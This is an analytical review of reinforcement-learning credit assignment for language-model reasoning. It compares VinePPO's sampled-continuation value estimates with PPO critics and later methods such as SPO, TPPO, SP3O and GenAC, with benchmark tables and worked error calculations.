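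For the 7B model on MATH, the critic's estimates differed from the reference by 0.11 on average. VinePPO's estimates, which are averages over nine continuations, differed by 0.03. The baselines of GRPO and of RLOO, a similar method that leaves a solution's own reward out of its baseline, differed by 0.15 and 0.18. Both methods use one number for a whole solution and don't try to estimate the value of intermediate prefixes. The critic had the whole prefix as input, but its average error was only 0.04 lower than that of GRPO's baseline, which is the average reward over eight solutions.

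Kazemnejad and colleagues also measured the share of estimates that fell within 0.05 of the reference. The critic's share started low and rose to 65% over training, while VinePPO's stayed between 70% and 90%.

VinePPO's share of estimates within 0.05 of the true value also implies that the policy was almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail from most prefixes. An average of nine results can only be 0, 1/9, 2/9 and so on. If the true value is 0.5, the nearest possible estimates are 0.44 and 0.56, so VinePPO can never be within 0.05. For any true value between 0.05 and 0.95, the chance of being that close is at most 39%. An overall share of 70% therefore requires at least half of the prefixes to have true values within 0.05 of 0 or 1, and a share of 90% requires more than four fifths.

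The critic often gave spuriously high estimates to prefixes from which the policy almost never succeeded, and low estimates to prefixes from which it almost always did. Its errors went in both directions, whereas the maximum in Q-learning pushes estimates upwards.

The critic did worst at comparing steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave its highest estimate to the step with the highest reference value. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and the critic stayed close to that for most of training, improving only slightly. VinePPO picked the best step with high accuracy throughout.

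This test counts every miss equally, whether the chosen step is worse by 0.01 or by 0.50. The study found that most steps hardly change the chance of success, so many misses could be harmless. But nine continuations cannot distinguish steps whose chances of success differ by only a few points. VinePPO's high accuracy therefore suggests that many test cases had one clearly better step, unless ties counted as correct. The average value lost by following the critic's choice would have been a more informative measure.

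### Why the errors grow along a solution

The critic's average error increased from the beginning of a solution to the end, while VinePPO's decreased. Late in training, the 7B model's critic had errors of roughly 0.06 to 0.10 on MATH, depending on the position in the solution, down from roughly 0.15 to 0.30 early in training.

VinePPO's estimates improve as a solution gets longer because the outcome becomes more certain, and sampling error shrinks as the value approaches 0 or 1. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic can rely on memorisation for early steps but has to generalise to later ones, which vary more. This is a hypothesis, because the study did not measure how familiar each prefix was.

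The training data make this plausible. Each problem came up eight times, with eight solutions each time, so the critic received 64 outcomes for the problem statement alone. A prefix covering most of a long solution may have occurred only once.

However, the errors could also grow without any memorisation. Suppose the policy solves a certain problem half the time and the critic outputs 0.5 at every prefix. This value is exactly right at the start, but near the end, half of the solutions have values close to 1 and the other half have values close to 0, so the critic's error is about 0.5. The error grows because the critic's output doesn't depend on what the solution contains, however familiar that content is.

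One way to separate the two explanations is to compare prefixes that have the same true value and position but differ in how closely they resemble training solutions. If unfamiliarity causes the critic's errors, they should be larger on the less familiar prefixes. Another way is to test the critic on problems it has never encountered. Memory would not help it with the early steps of these problems, so its accuracy advantage on early steps over late ones should shrink.

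A related experiment in the study raised the sampling temperature, which makes the policy's solutions more varied. Over the first third of training, VinePPO learned faster at higher temperatures, while PPO gained nothing and diverged at 1.0, the highest temperature tested. This is consistent with a critic that judges unfamiliar text badly, but it isn't a direct test, because temperature also changes the data the policy generates and the noise in its gradients.

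### How a critic can explain the variance and still fail to rank

Kazemnejad and colleagues checked that the critic had trained properly before attributing problems to it. They measured its *explained variance*, which is 1 minus the ratio of the critic's total squared error to the total squared deviation of the true values from their mean. A perfect critic scores 1, and one that always outputs the mean scores 0. The PPO critics scored between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates a good fit.

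A high score is compatible with near-chance ranking because most of the variance can lie between problems, while ranking depends on differences within a problem. Consider two invented problems with five possible next steps each:

| | True values of the five steps | Critic's estimate for every step |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Hard problem | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.2 |

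The mean of all ten values is 0.5, and their squared deviations from it sum to 1.1. Of this, 0.9 comes from the difference between the two problems and 0.2 from differences between steps within each problem. The critic predicts the difference between problems exactly but none of the differences between steps, so its explained variance is 1 − 0.2/1.1 = 0.82. Its average error is 0.12, close to the 0.11 that Kazemnejad and colleagues measured. Yet because it cannot distinguish between steps, it picks the best step only 20% of the time.

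The critic could even rank the steps within each problem backwards. If its estimates for the easy problem ran from 0.75 for the best step to 0.85 for the worst, with the same pattern around 0.2 for the hard problem, its explained variance would still be 0.72.

The real critics were probably not this extreme, since they had some information about how a solution was going. But the example shows that explained variance does not measure whether a critic can compare steps. Measuring that would require computing explained variance separately within each problem or each set of alternative next steps.

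### Replacing the critic with sampled continuations

VinePPO keeps PPO's policy update and changes how the advantages are computed:

1. The policy writes several complete solutions to each problem.
2. The algorithm divides each solution into steps, for example at line breaks.
3. At each boundary, it feeds the text so far back into the current policy and samples K independent continuations.
4. The share of correct continuations becomes the value of that prefix.
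5. Each step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it. For the last step, the solution's actual reward takes the place of the value after it.
6. Every token in a step receives that step's advantage, and PPO updates the policy on the original solutions.

The algorithm uses the continuations only to estimate values and does not train on them. Its default is K = 9.

In one of the study's examples, the problem gives nonzero real numbers a and b such that (2 − 7i)(a + bi) is purely imaginary and asks for a/b. The estimated value is 0.4 at the start and stays there after the policy's first line, which introduces the expansion of the product. The value rises to 1.0 after the second line, which carries out the expansion. The remaining steps have an advantage of zero because the policy always finishes correctly from there.

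If the true value is V, the average of K continuations has a standard error of √(V(1 − V)/K), which is about 0.17 at V = 0.5 and K = 9. The advantage is the difference between two such averages, so its standard error is about 0.24 when both values are near 0.5.

In the algebra problem from the first section, the value is 0.90 before the policy expands the bracket, 0.99 after the correct step and 0.09 after the slip. A typical result might be 8 successes in 9 rollouts before the step and 1 in 9 after the slip. The slip's estimated advantage is then 0.11 − 0.89 = −0.78, close to the true −0.81. The standard error is about 0.14, so the estimate will almost never make the slip look like a good step.

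The correct step is harder to detect because its true advantage is only +0.09. About 39% of the time, both prefixes get the same number of successes, so the step receives no credit. About 3% to 4% of the time, its estimated advantage is negative. With K = 9, the estimates therefore reliably identify decisive mistakes but not small improvements.

Another of the study's examples may show such noise. The policy adds 2 to (4 + 3c)/7 by rewriting 2 as 14/7. Two of its steps have estimated advantages of −0.3 and +0.4, although Kazemnejad and colleagues describe them as neither meaningfully wrong nor insightful. The advantages of neighbouring steps both depend on the estimated value of the state between them, so if that estimate is too low by chance, the first step's advantage falls and the second's rises by the same amount.

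Such errors average out over many samples. Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that the policy gradient is unbiased for any K, even K = 1, because each sampled average is correct in expectation. VinePPO can therefore subtract neighbouring values, as GAE does at λ = 0, without the bias a learned critic would introduce.

Rollout estimates are unbiased only if the continuations come from the right distribution. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on assigning credit in language-model training, states that the compared branches must start from the same effective state and use the same continuation policy, length limit and answer checker. Zhang also notes that feeding text back into a model does not exactly restore its earlier internal state, and recommends repeating nominally identical branches to measure the noise this adds. A larger problem arises in tasks where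 feeding text back in cannot reset the environment.

### Accuracy and training time

Kazemnejad and colleagues gave all the methods the same starting models and the same number of training solutions. They tuned PPO's settings extensively and then reused them for VinePPO, which if anything favours PPO. Test accuracy, averaged over 16 evaluation runs, was as follows:

| Model and problems | Before training | GRPO | PPO | VinePPO |
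|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B, GSM8K | 40.3% | 44.6% | 50.1% | 53.4% |
| RhoMath 1.1B, MATH | 15.5% | 17.8% | 18.1% | 23.0% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | 69.6% | 74.8% | 78.9% | 80.1% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH | 32.8% | 36.4% | 42.8% | 46.0% |

VinePPO scored highest in all four settings, beating PPO by 1.2 to 4.9 points. Its lead was larger on MATH than on GSM8K for both models. It also reached higher test accuracy than the other methods at the same training accuracy, so its advantage didn't come only from fitting the training problems faster.

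PPO in turn beat GRPO, which has no critic, in all four settings, by up to 6.4 points. It did so even though its critic ranked steps barely better than chance, which would be expected if the critic served mainly as a baseline.

VinePPO's accuracy rose with the number of continuations sampled per prefix (K). For RhoMath on MATH, accuracy was 19.9% at K = 1, 21.2% at K = 3 and 23.0% at K = 9. On GSM8K, the figures were 50.1%, 51.9% and 53.4%. PPO also scored 50.1% on GSM8K, matching VinePPO at K = 1.

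The extra sampling made each training step slower. With RhoMath on MATH, a step took 380 seconds, compared with 80 for PPO, and with DeepSeekMath it took 583 seconds, compared with 312. But VinePPO needed fewer steps, so it reached PPO's best accuracy 3.0 times faster in wall-clock time with RhoMath and 1.51 times faster with DeepSeekMath. It also saved the memory a critic uses, which is 112 gigabytes for a 7B model, including the optimiser.

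The 3.0-fold speed-up given for RhoMath is hard to reconcile with the study's other numbers. VinePPO reportedly needed 9 times fewer steps, but each step took 4.75 times as long on average, which implies a speed-up of about 1.9. For DeepSeekMath, 2.8 times fewer steps at 1.87 times the duration gives a speed-up of 1.5, which matches the reported figure.

### What caused the improvement

Kazemnejad and colleagues say that the runs differ only in how they estimate values, so comparing them isolates the effect of better credit assignment. But the PPO runs used λ = 1, which the researchers chose through a hyperparameter search. The advantage was therefore R − V(s), and the critic's inability to rank next steps could not directly steer the policy. Apart from the effects of clipping and normalisation, the critic's errors only made the gradient noisier.

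VinePPO replaces both terms with average rewards over sampled continuations. It uses continuations from before the step in place of the critic's value estimate, and continuations from after the step in place of the final reward. The second change makes the estimate depend much less on chance in the rest of the solution.

To compare the two effects, suppose the value is 0.5 both before and after a step, so the step's true advantage is zero. With a perfect critic, PPO estimates the advantage as +0.5 or −0.5 depending on the outcome, a typical error of 0.50. A critic that is off by 0.11 raises this only to 0.51. VinePPO with K = 9 has a typical error of 0.24. Nearly all of VinePPO's gain at this prefix comes from averaging over later outcomes, and a better critic would barely help PPO.

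When success is certain, however, the true value is 1, and VinePPO gives every remaining token an advantage of exactly zero. If the critic outputs 0.89, PPO gives these tokens an advantage of +0.11, even though they can't affect the outcome. This could add up to a substantial difference, because most prefixes had values near 0 or 1. It may also explain why VinePPO did so well with only one continuation per prefix (K = 1). In that setting it is noisier than PPO at a value of 0.5, with a typical error of 0.71, but it is exact when the outcome is certain.

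VinePPO also leaves steps with zero advantage out of the loss. Kazemnejad and colleagues say this avoids unnecessary changes to the policy. VinePPO was more accurate than PPO at the same distance from the starting policy.

A later result suggests that training on fewer tokens may matter a great deal. In *Segment Policy Optimization*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained RhoMath on GSM8K with a codebase built on VinePPO's. They tried a version of GRPO that updates only the tokens the policy had given a probability below 0.9, reasoning that the policy had no real choice at the others. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 53.6%, about the same as VinePPO's 53.4%, without any value estimates for intermediate prefixes. Skipping tokens can therefore produce a gain of this size, though the result does not show that VinePPO's gains came from doing so.

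A cleaner experiment would keep PPO's advantage, R − V(s), and replace only the critic's estimate with a Monte Carlo value. If most of the improvement remained, it would have come from replacing bad baselines. If it disappeared, the benefit would have come from averaging over later outcomes or from the choice of tokens. The study is strong evidence that sampled advantages train better policies than PPO's in these settings, but much weaker evidence that spurious high values misled PPO.

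### Limits of the comparison

VinePPO's accuracy as an estimator was predictable without an experiment. Its nine continuations and the 256 reference continuations come from the same policy, and the same answer checker grades them, so the only expected difference between them is sampling error, which the formula gives. Comparing them can't reveal faults they share. For example, if a length limit cut off continuations that would have succeeded, both the estimate and the reference would be too low. The critic's task is harder because it has to predict the outcome without generating any text.

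The findings about the critic also come from a single method of training it and from two small models that wrote short solutions. The evaluation allowed at most 1,024 tokens per answer, whereas Zhang reports that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, used about 23,000 on average on that year's AIME. Models that reason at such length often check and correct their work, so a value that has dropped after a mistake may recover later. Most values in the study were near 0 or 1, but the distribution may be quite different for these models.

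Solution length increases the required computation even more. Suppose a solution has L tokens divided into steps of s tokens, and each continuation is as long as the part of the solution it replaces. The continuations then require about K · L²/(2s) tokens in total. With K = 9 and steps of 50 tokens, a 400-token solution needs about 14,000 extra tokens, or 36 times its own length, though inference software can generate many short continuations in parallel. A 23,000-token solution needs about 48 million extra tokens. Doubling the step length halves the total, but the total still grows with the square of the solution's length.

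### Segment Policy Optimization

Guo and colleagues reduce the computation by estimating values at fewer places. Their method, SPO, divides a solution into segments that need not coincide with reasoning steps. For short solutions, it ends a segment after every fifth *cutpoint*, a token with a probability below 0.9. Where the policy is nearly certain of the next token, its chance of success can hardly change, so sampling again there would waste computation. In one of their examples, the policy should multiply 24 maple trees by $300 but writes 600 instead of 24. The digit 6, where the solution goes wrong, is a cutpoint.

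With nine continuations per boundary, this version reached 56.7% on GSM8K with RhoMath, compared with VinePPO's 53.4%, and spent less time generating text. Part of the gain came from updating only the cutpoint tokens, as accuracy was 55.0% when all tokens in a segment received the advantage. On MATH with DeepSeekMath, SPO roughly matched VinePPO with far fewer segments. On GSM8K, segments of two cutpoints did slightly better than segments of five, and segments of 100 did much worse.

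For longer solutions, even this takes too much computation, so Guo and colleagues use a tree. The policy writes six first segments for a problem, six continuations of each, and six completions of each of those, giving 216 solutions. A prefix's value is the average reward of the solutions below it, and a segment's advantage is its value minus the average for the segments that share its parent. Every segment with a non-zero advantage can serve as training data, whereas VinePPO discards its continuations.

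The tree also saves tokens because solutions share their beginnings. With segments of 600 tokens and solutions of 2,048 tokens, it needs about 208,000 tokens, less than half of the 442,000 that 216 separate solutions would take. However, its value estimates vary in precision. A prefix at the second level has only six completions below it, so the standard error of its estimate can be as high as 0.20. The final part of each solution has no further samples, so its value is that solution's reward of 0 or 1.

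Guo and colleagues tested the tree on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. They trained it with a limit of 2,000 tokens, then 4,000, and left out VinePPO, which they considered impractical at this length. On 500 MATH problems with a 4,000-token limit, SPO scored 82.8% and GRPO 75.2%. With a 32,000-token limit, the scores were 84.8% and 84.0%. SPO's advantage almost vanished when both models had room to finish, so it had mostly taught the model to reach its answers in fewer tokens.

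### Cheaper sampling in 2026

Recent methods sample at even fewer places. *PROVER*, the method in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), has a language-model judge compare several attempts at a task and select one segment that may have been decisive. It then samples continuations only at the start and end of that segment. The amount of sampling no longer depends on the number of steps, but the estimate is useful only if the judge selects the right segment.

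In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the policy marks the boundaries of its own thoughts as it writes. This avoids cutting a thought in half, which can happen when text is divided at fixed intervals. The policy then identifies a thought that seems wrong, and training restarts from the prefix just before it. Because the policy wrote that prefix in the same format, it doesn't have to continue from unfamiliar text.

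Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, judge that VinePPO and SPO both require too much computation to be practical for modern long reasoning. Their own method samples continuations from a single point in each solution. It keeps the first 90% of the solution's reasoning, generates eight continuations and replaces the solution's reward with their average success rate. Eight continuations of the last tenth roughly double the computation needed for generation. The rest of the algorithm is GRPO, except that if a solution has a wrong answer but a positive advantage, a correct continuation replaces its ending.

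The VinePPO study first measured how much a final answer depends on chance. When a short solution to a hard problem was correct, continuations sampled from 90% of the way through it were correct only 74% of the time on average. Many wrong solutions also contained reasoning from which the policy could often reach the correct answer. GRPO would reward or penalise all of this reasoning based on how the last tenth turned out.

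The method raised the accuracy of Nemotron-3-Nano, a 30-billion-parameter model, on the 2026 AIME from 89.6% to 95.4%, while ordinary GRPO reached 91.5%. A Qwen model of the same size reached 90.0%, compared with 89.0% for GRPO. Coding results were mixed. On one of the two coding tests, GRPO did slightly better with Nemotron, and GRPO with many more solutions per problem did better with Qwen. Qian and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint by its scores on the same tests they report, so the absolute figures are probably somewhat too high for every method.

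These experiments help answer the question that VinePPO left open. Qian and colleagues ran a version of GRPO with 128 solutions per problem instead of 16, which gives a much more precise baseline. Nemotron trained this way reached only 91.9% on the 2026 AIME. Averaging over the end of each solution helped far more than improving the baseline, as the calculation for a value of 0.5 would suggest. Replacing wrong endings may account for some of the difference.

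Where the continuations began mattered more than how many there were. Two per solution gave 94.6%, and sixteen gave 95.2%. Starting them after 50% of the reasoning gave 94.8%, but starting them after 25% or less made the model worse than before training. The value of an early prefix depends mostly on the problem, so it reveals little about the solution's reasoning. Starting after 99% gave 90.6%, because by then the text often contains the answer and all the continuations repeat it.

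None of these lower-compute methods gives a value at every step, as a critic does with one pass through a network. *TPPO* keeps a learned critic and aims to improve its estimates without additional sampling during training.

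## Later measurements of critics: flat values, wrong directions and unfamiliar problems

Four studies published in 2026 again compared critics with Monte Carlo values, mostly using newer models and longer solutions than the VinePPO study. They agree that a PPO critic distinguishes easy problems from hard ones much better than good steps from bad ones. Their explanations differ, and each study proposes a fix that avoids sampling continuations at every step.

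### A benchmark against the group average

*Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces the State Value Estimation Benchmark (SVEB), which scores a method by the average absolute difference between its estimates and Monte Carlo values. The first test used about 5,000 prefixes from about 1,000 mathematics problems, with 20 continuations per prefix. Chen and colleagues froze the policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and trained only the critic, so changes in the policy could not cause the critic's errors.

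On data it had not trained on, the critic had an average error of 0.161, compared with 0.164 for the group average that GRPO uses as its baseline. Training the critic on the test data lowered its error only to 0.152. With bootstrapped targets (λ = 0.95), the two critic errors were slightly higher, at 0.169 and 0.158. The critic's estimates were also close to the group average for most prefixes, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the critic degenerates into that average.

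The test favors the group average over the critic. The average is based on 40 attempts at the same problem, while a critic must estimate an unfamiliar problem's difficulty from its text. The benchmark also excludes problems that the policy solves less than 10% or more than 80% of the time, which removes many of the differences between problems that critics predict best. Matching the average under these conditions takes some skill, but PPO uses a critic for information about the individual prefix, and this critic provided very little.

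The reference values are also noisy, so even a perfect value model would have a measured error above zero. If a prefix has value V, the outcome of one continuation differs from the reference by 2V(1 − V) on average. Chen and colleagues measured this difference as 0.223 for a 3-billion-parameter model, which implies an average error of up to about 0.075 in a reference based on 20 continuations.

Both of their repairs reuse other attempts at the same problem. *Numca* groups prefixes that contain the same set of numbers and averages the final rewards of the solutions that pass through each group. This lowered the error on number-heavy problems from 0.164 to 0.136 but did not help on science questions, which contain few numbers. The published algorithm includes a solution's own reward in the average, so if no other solution contains the same numbers, the estimated value equals that reward, the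 advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from those tokens.

*Hista* compares the policy's internal activations at different prefixes of the same problem. It estimates a prefix's value by averaging the final rewards of the most similar prefixes, giving closer matches more weight. On general mathematics its error was 0.145, compared with 0.160 for an average of two fresh continuations, 0.187 for a critic trained on the test data and 0.208 for the group average. Chen and colleagues prove that this weighting cannot make the estimate more biased than the group average, but they assume most of what they set out to prove, namely that the weights move the estimate in the right direction and not too far.

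The better values improved training only slightly. Adding Hista to DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raised average mathematics accuracy by 0.5 to 1.6 points across five Qwen2.5 base models. With a newer 1.7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 0.4 points.

### Value flattening

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, studied how a critic's value estimates change within a response. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO at λ = 1, then sampled 128 to 256 continuations from each of 19 points in 64 responses. The Monte Carlo values calculated from these continuations often jumped between neighbouring points, while the critic's estimates barely moved and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. Li and colleagues call this *value flattening*. As training went on, the critic became better at telling successful responses from failed ones, but a smaller share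 of the variation in its estimates came from within responses.

They trace part of the problem to the critic's loss. At λ = 1, every prefix of a response has the same target, the final reward R. If the response has T prefixes with estimates v₁ to v_T and a mean estimate of v̄, the squared loss splits into two parts:

(1/T) Σ (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (v_t − v̄)².

The cross term disappears because the deviations from v̄ sum to zero. The first part measures how well the mean estimate fits the outcome. The second part is the variance of the estimates within the response, so the loss penalises every change in value, including correct ones.

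The algebra problem from the first section shows the effect. The true value is 0.90 before the policy expands the bracket and 0.09 after the slip. If the response then fails, a critic that outputs these values has an average loss of 0.409 over the two prefixes, while a flat critic that outputs their mean, 0.495, at both has a lower loss of 0.245.

The ordering reverses when the loss is averaged over many responses. The policy takes the correct step nine times in ten, which leads to a value of 0.99. The true values have an average loss of 0.054, compared with 0.090 for a critic that always outputs 0.90. As with outcome-supervised value models, the average loss is lowest at the true values. The variance penalty therefore favours flat estimates only while the critic cannot reliably tell the slip from the correct step, in which case 0.90 is the best available output after both.

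Redundancy is the second cause that Li and colleagues propose. Neighbouring prefixes differ by one token, so the critic represents them almost identically, and training on them shifts its parameters in nearly the same direction. Li and colleagues found that this similarity declines with distance between positions. Training on every token therefore repeats much the same update thousands of times, which can pull neighbouring estimates together.

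Li and colleagues tested whether flattening also occurs outside language, using FrozenLake, a grid game in which an agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. Each cell's value is the probability of reaching the goal from it. When they enlarged the grid and kept the training settings fixed, the critic's estimates became smoother and less accurate. They attribute this to the larger number of states. But with fixed settings, a larger grid can also leave each cell with less training data, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

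Their repair, SP³O, changes only the positions at which the critic is trained. Instead of every token, it uses the prefixes ending 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through a response, plus one at 95% if the response has at least 6,144 tokens. At the three main positions, the critic's squared error in tracking changes within a response fell by 36%, 11% and 21%. The new critic trains on these same positions, so its errors elsewhere may have fallen by less.

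The policies also improved, as average accuracy on seven mathematics tests rose from 37.6% with PPO to 45.6% with SP³O for the 4-billion-parameter model, and from 48.5% to 50.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model. With GRPO, the two models scored 39.3% and 47.9%. The smaller model's gain is large partly because its PPO run was weak, scoring below GRPO.

One control experiment is hard to reconcile with either proposed cause. Training the critic on three randomly placed prefixes gave 36.6%, slightly below ordinary PPO, while fixed positions at 20%, 50% and 80% gave 44.7%. Random placement also limits the variance penalty to three estimates, and in a response of several thousand tokens the prefixes usually end hundreds of tokens apart. If the penalty and the redundant updates were the main problems, random placement should have helped too. Using consistent positions therefore seems to matter,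 and neither proposed cause explains why.

Without the extra position 95% of the way through the response, accuracy was 44.1% and repetitive text appeared in 18.3% of responses, compared with 1.1% when that position was included. Some of SP³O's benefit may therefore come from preventing runaway repetition in long responses, rather than from better credit for individual steps.

### Estimates that move in the wrong direction

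In *TPPO*, Wang and colleagues checked whether the critic's estimate rose and fell with the Monte Carlo value. They took nine evenly spaced points in each response of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and sampled 128 continuations from each. The PPO critic had the direction right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last. In one response, the policy moved from the correct statement that sin²x = 0 to the false claim that x = 0 is the only solution. The Monte Carlo value dropped by 0.992, while the critic's estimate rose by 0.036.

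Wang and colleagues treat 50% as chance, but the share expected from an uninformed critic depends on how often values rise. In the algebra example, the value rises slightly nine times in ten and falls sharply one time in ten. A critic that ignored the content would be right 90% of the time there if its estimates always rose, and 10% of the time if they always fell. A result of 45.91% is clearly poor, but it does not show that the critic had learned to judge steps in reverse, because a slight trend in its estimates along the response could produce the same result.

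#### Adding up evidence in log-odds

Their repair starts from Bayes' rule. If a prefix has value V, its odds of success are V/(1 − V). After the policy writes a token or step a, the odds are multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which compares how often a appears at that point in solutions that succeed and in solutions that fail. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds after a = log-odds before a + log [P(a | success) / P(a | failure)].

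In the algebra problem, the odds of success before the step are 0.90/0.10 = 9. The correct step appears in 99% of successful continuations and 9% of failed ones, a ratio of 11. The new odds are 99, which correspond to a value of 0.99. The slip appears in 1% of successes and 91% of failures, so the odds fall from 9 to about 0.1 and the value falls to 0.09.

A standard critic outputs a separate value for each prefix. TPPO's critic instead outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far, and converts the total into a probability. It trains on final outcomes with cross-entropy, a loss that heavily penalises confident mistakes. Each token's number affects every later estimate, so its training signal is the sum of the errors from that token onwards.

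This structure changes which sequences of probabilities the critic can easily learn, but it doesn't let the critic represent any new ones, because any sequence of probabilities between 0 and 1 can be written as a running total of log-odds. Wang and colleagues also point out that the identity holds for true values and does not guarantee that the learned numbers match the true likelihood ratios.

#### Can two percentage points explain eight?

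To isolate the effect of the new structure, Wang and colleagues froze the policy and trained both kinds of critic with the same loss. TPPO's critic got the direction right 52.7% of the time, and the standard critic 50.7%. In full training, TPPO raised average mathematics accuracy over PPO by 7.0 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 8.4 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. These gains are surprisingly large, given that the critic's accuracy on direction was only 2 points higher.

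The gap in direction was wider during joint training, at 3.9 to 6.8 points over the last four checkpoints. But each critic was scoring its own policy's responses, so differences between the policies contributed to the gap.

The signs of the advantages improved much more. Wang and colleagues computed reference advantages from Monte Carlo values and found that TPPO's agreed with them in sign 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's at those four checkpoints. This agreement is weak evidence about the critics, because at λ = 1 the advantage is R minus the estimate, so any critic that stays between 0 and 1 gives a positive advantage to a success and a negative one to a failure. The exception occurs when all 128 continuations from a prefix end the same way as the response. The reference advantage is then exactly zero and the critic's almost never is, so the measure records a disagreement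 for almost any estimate.

The score therefore depends mainly on how many prefixes still had an uncertain outcome. Another of the study's figures shows this: the share of intervals between neighbouring points in which the Monte Carlo value changed at all. TPPO's lead on that share closely tracks its lead in advantage signs:

| Policy updates | TPPO's lead in advantage-sign agreement (points) | TPPO's lead in share of intervals with a changing value (points) |
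|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 15.3 | 13.8 |
| 300 | 16.6 | 14.8 |
| 400 | 19.9 | 19.8 |
| 500 | 19.4 | 18.9 |

Nearly all of the apparent improvement therefore comes from a difference between the policies. Under PPO, more prefixes had become certain to succeed or certain to fail.

There are other reasons to doubt that better tracking of direction caused most of the gain. At λ = 1, the critic's direction errors cancel from the expected gradient and only add noise. After 100 updates, the two critics tracked direction equally well. The Hista results also support this doubt, since reducing value error by 30% compared with the group average raised accuracy by about one point, though the baseline there was GRPO-style training.

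More stable training is a plausible alternative explanation for TPPO's lead. TPPO's policy had smaller gradients and kept more variety in its outputs. On the coding test LiveCodeBench, PPO training lowered a model's score from 61.9% to 57.6%, while TPPO raised it to 73.1%, so part of TPPO's lead there came from avoiding the drop that PPO caused. The loss function also matters. A standard critic trained with cross-entropy did better than ordinary PPO, while TPPO's critic trained with squared error deteriorated early and ended up well below the others, so the running total helps only when combined with cross-entropy.

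These results don't rule out a real improvement in credit assignment. The direction measure gives a change of 0.01 the same weight as one of 0.99, so a critic could improve on the few decisive steps and gain only two points overall. TPPO's critic also had lower absolute error at every position tested on AIME problems. Measuring accuracy separately for large drops in value would test this more directly. Six researchers worked on both this study and the one on value flattening, so the two are not fully independent evidence that PPO critics miss changes in value.

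### Bigger critics and critics that reason

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that larger critics had about the same error as smaller ones when predicting the success of a single frozen model, Qwen3-8B-Base. They trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using ten random seeds for each size, and tested them on 14,190 prefixes. The error varied sharply between seeds.

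#### The argument from circuit complexity

Shan and colleagues argue that critics are limited because they produce a value in one pass through the network. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass performs a fixed number of operations in sequence, however wide the layers are. Complexity theorists have shown that such a network, with limited numerical precision, can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that a step-by-step computation can solve in polynomial time.

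Earlier work constructs decision processes in which computing the value of a state is as hard as any problem in P. If P is larger than TC⁰, no fixed-depth network can output those values correctly in one pass. A network that writes out intermediate reasoning can compute them, because each token it generates feeds into the next pass and so adds a sequential step to the computation.

The argument shows that some value functions are hard to compute, but not that the value function for mathematics solutions is one of them. It concerns specially constructed problems and the value under the best possible policy, whereas a PPO critic estimates the value under one particular policy. It also concerns exact computation in the worst case, so it does not predict the average error on competition mathematics. The theoretical power of written reasoning depends on its length growing with the size of the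 problem, and Shan and colleagues acknowledge that practical limits restrict this. Their critic writes about 300 tokens per estimate.

#### The generative critic

The GenAC method has the critic reason in text about a partial solution and then rate the solution's chance of success with a whole number from 0 to 10. The prompt includes the policy's size and its recent average success rate. Training rewards the critic for small squared errors against actual outcomes. Unlike the standard critics, GenAC critics improved with size. They also had lower errors than the standard critics at every size and varied less between seeds.

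This fits the complexity argument, but the two kinds of critic differ in more than written reasoning. Removing the information about the policy raised the generative critic's squared error from 0.051 to 0.058, nearly half the way to the standard critic's 0.067. The generative critic also keeps its original output layer, while the standard critic must learn a new one.

General ability is not enough to estimate values well. GPT-5, a much stronger model than the one under evaluation, had a squared error of 0.129 when its prompt included details about that model and 0.164 when it didn't. Its error was about twice that of the trained standard critic. GPT-5 had little information about which mistakes the evaluated model tends to make and how often it recovers from them.

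Shan and colleagues also tested how often each critic picked the best of several possible next segments. With eight options, the standard critic was right 20.4% of the time and the generative critic 33.2%, compared with 12.5% for random choice. The standard critic improved relative to chance as options were added, from 1.2 times the random rate with two options to 1.6 times with eight, although Shan and colleagues describe it as falling towards chance. It was weak at ranking steps, but not as close to chance as the critic in the VinePPO study.

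In training, GenAC averaged 51.9% on six mathematics tests, and each update took about 2.1 times as much computation as a PPO update. Three runs with a pretrained standard critic scored between 50.4% and 51.2%, and three GRPO runs scored between 49.5% and 50.2%. Shan and colleagues report only one GenAC run, so its 0.7-point lead over the best standard-critic run is only suggestive.

#### Errors on unfamiliar problems

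The study also comes closest to testing unfamiliarity. After training both critics on one set of mathematics problems, Shan and colleagues measured their squared errors on three others, ordered by how much they judged each to differ from the training set:

| Test problems | Shift from training | Standard critic | Generative critic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (held-out problems) | None | 0.067 | 0.053 | 20% |
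| MATH-500 (easier competition problems) | Mild | 0.131 | 0.080 | 39% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition problems) | Moderate | 0.052 | 0.025 | 53% |
| GPQA (science questions) | High | 0.058 | 0.030 | 49% |

The standard critic's error doubles on MATH-500, then falls below its original level on both AIME and GPQA, so it does not rise steadily with the shift. Taken alone, these figures would suggest that the critic is more accurate on unfamiliar competition problems and science questions than on familiar mathematics.

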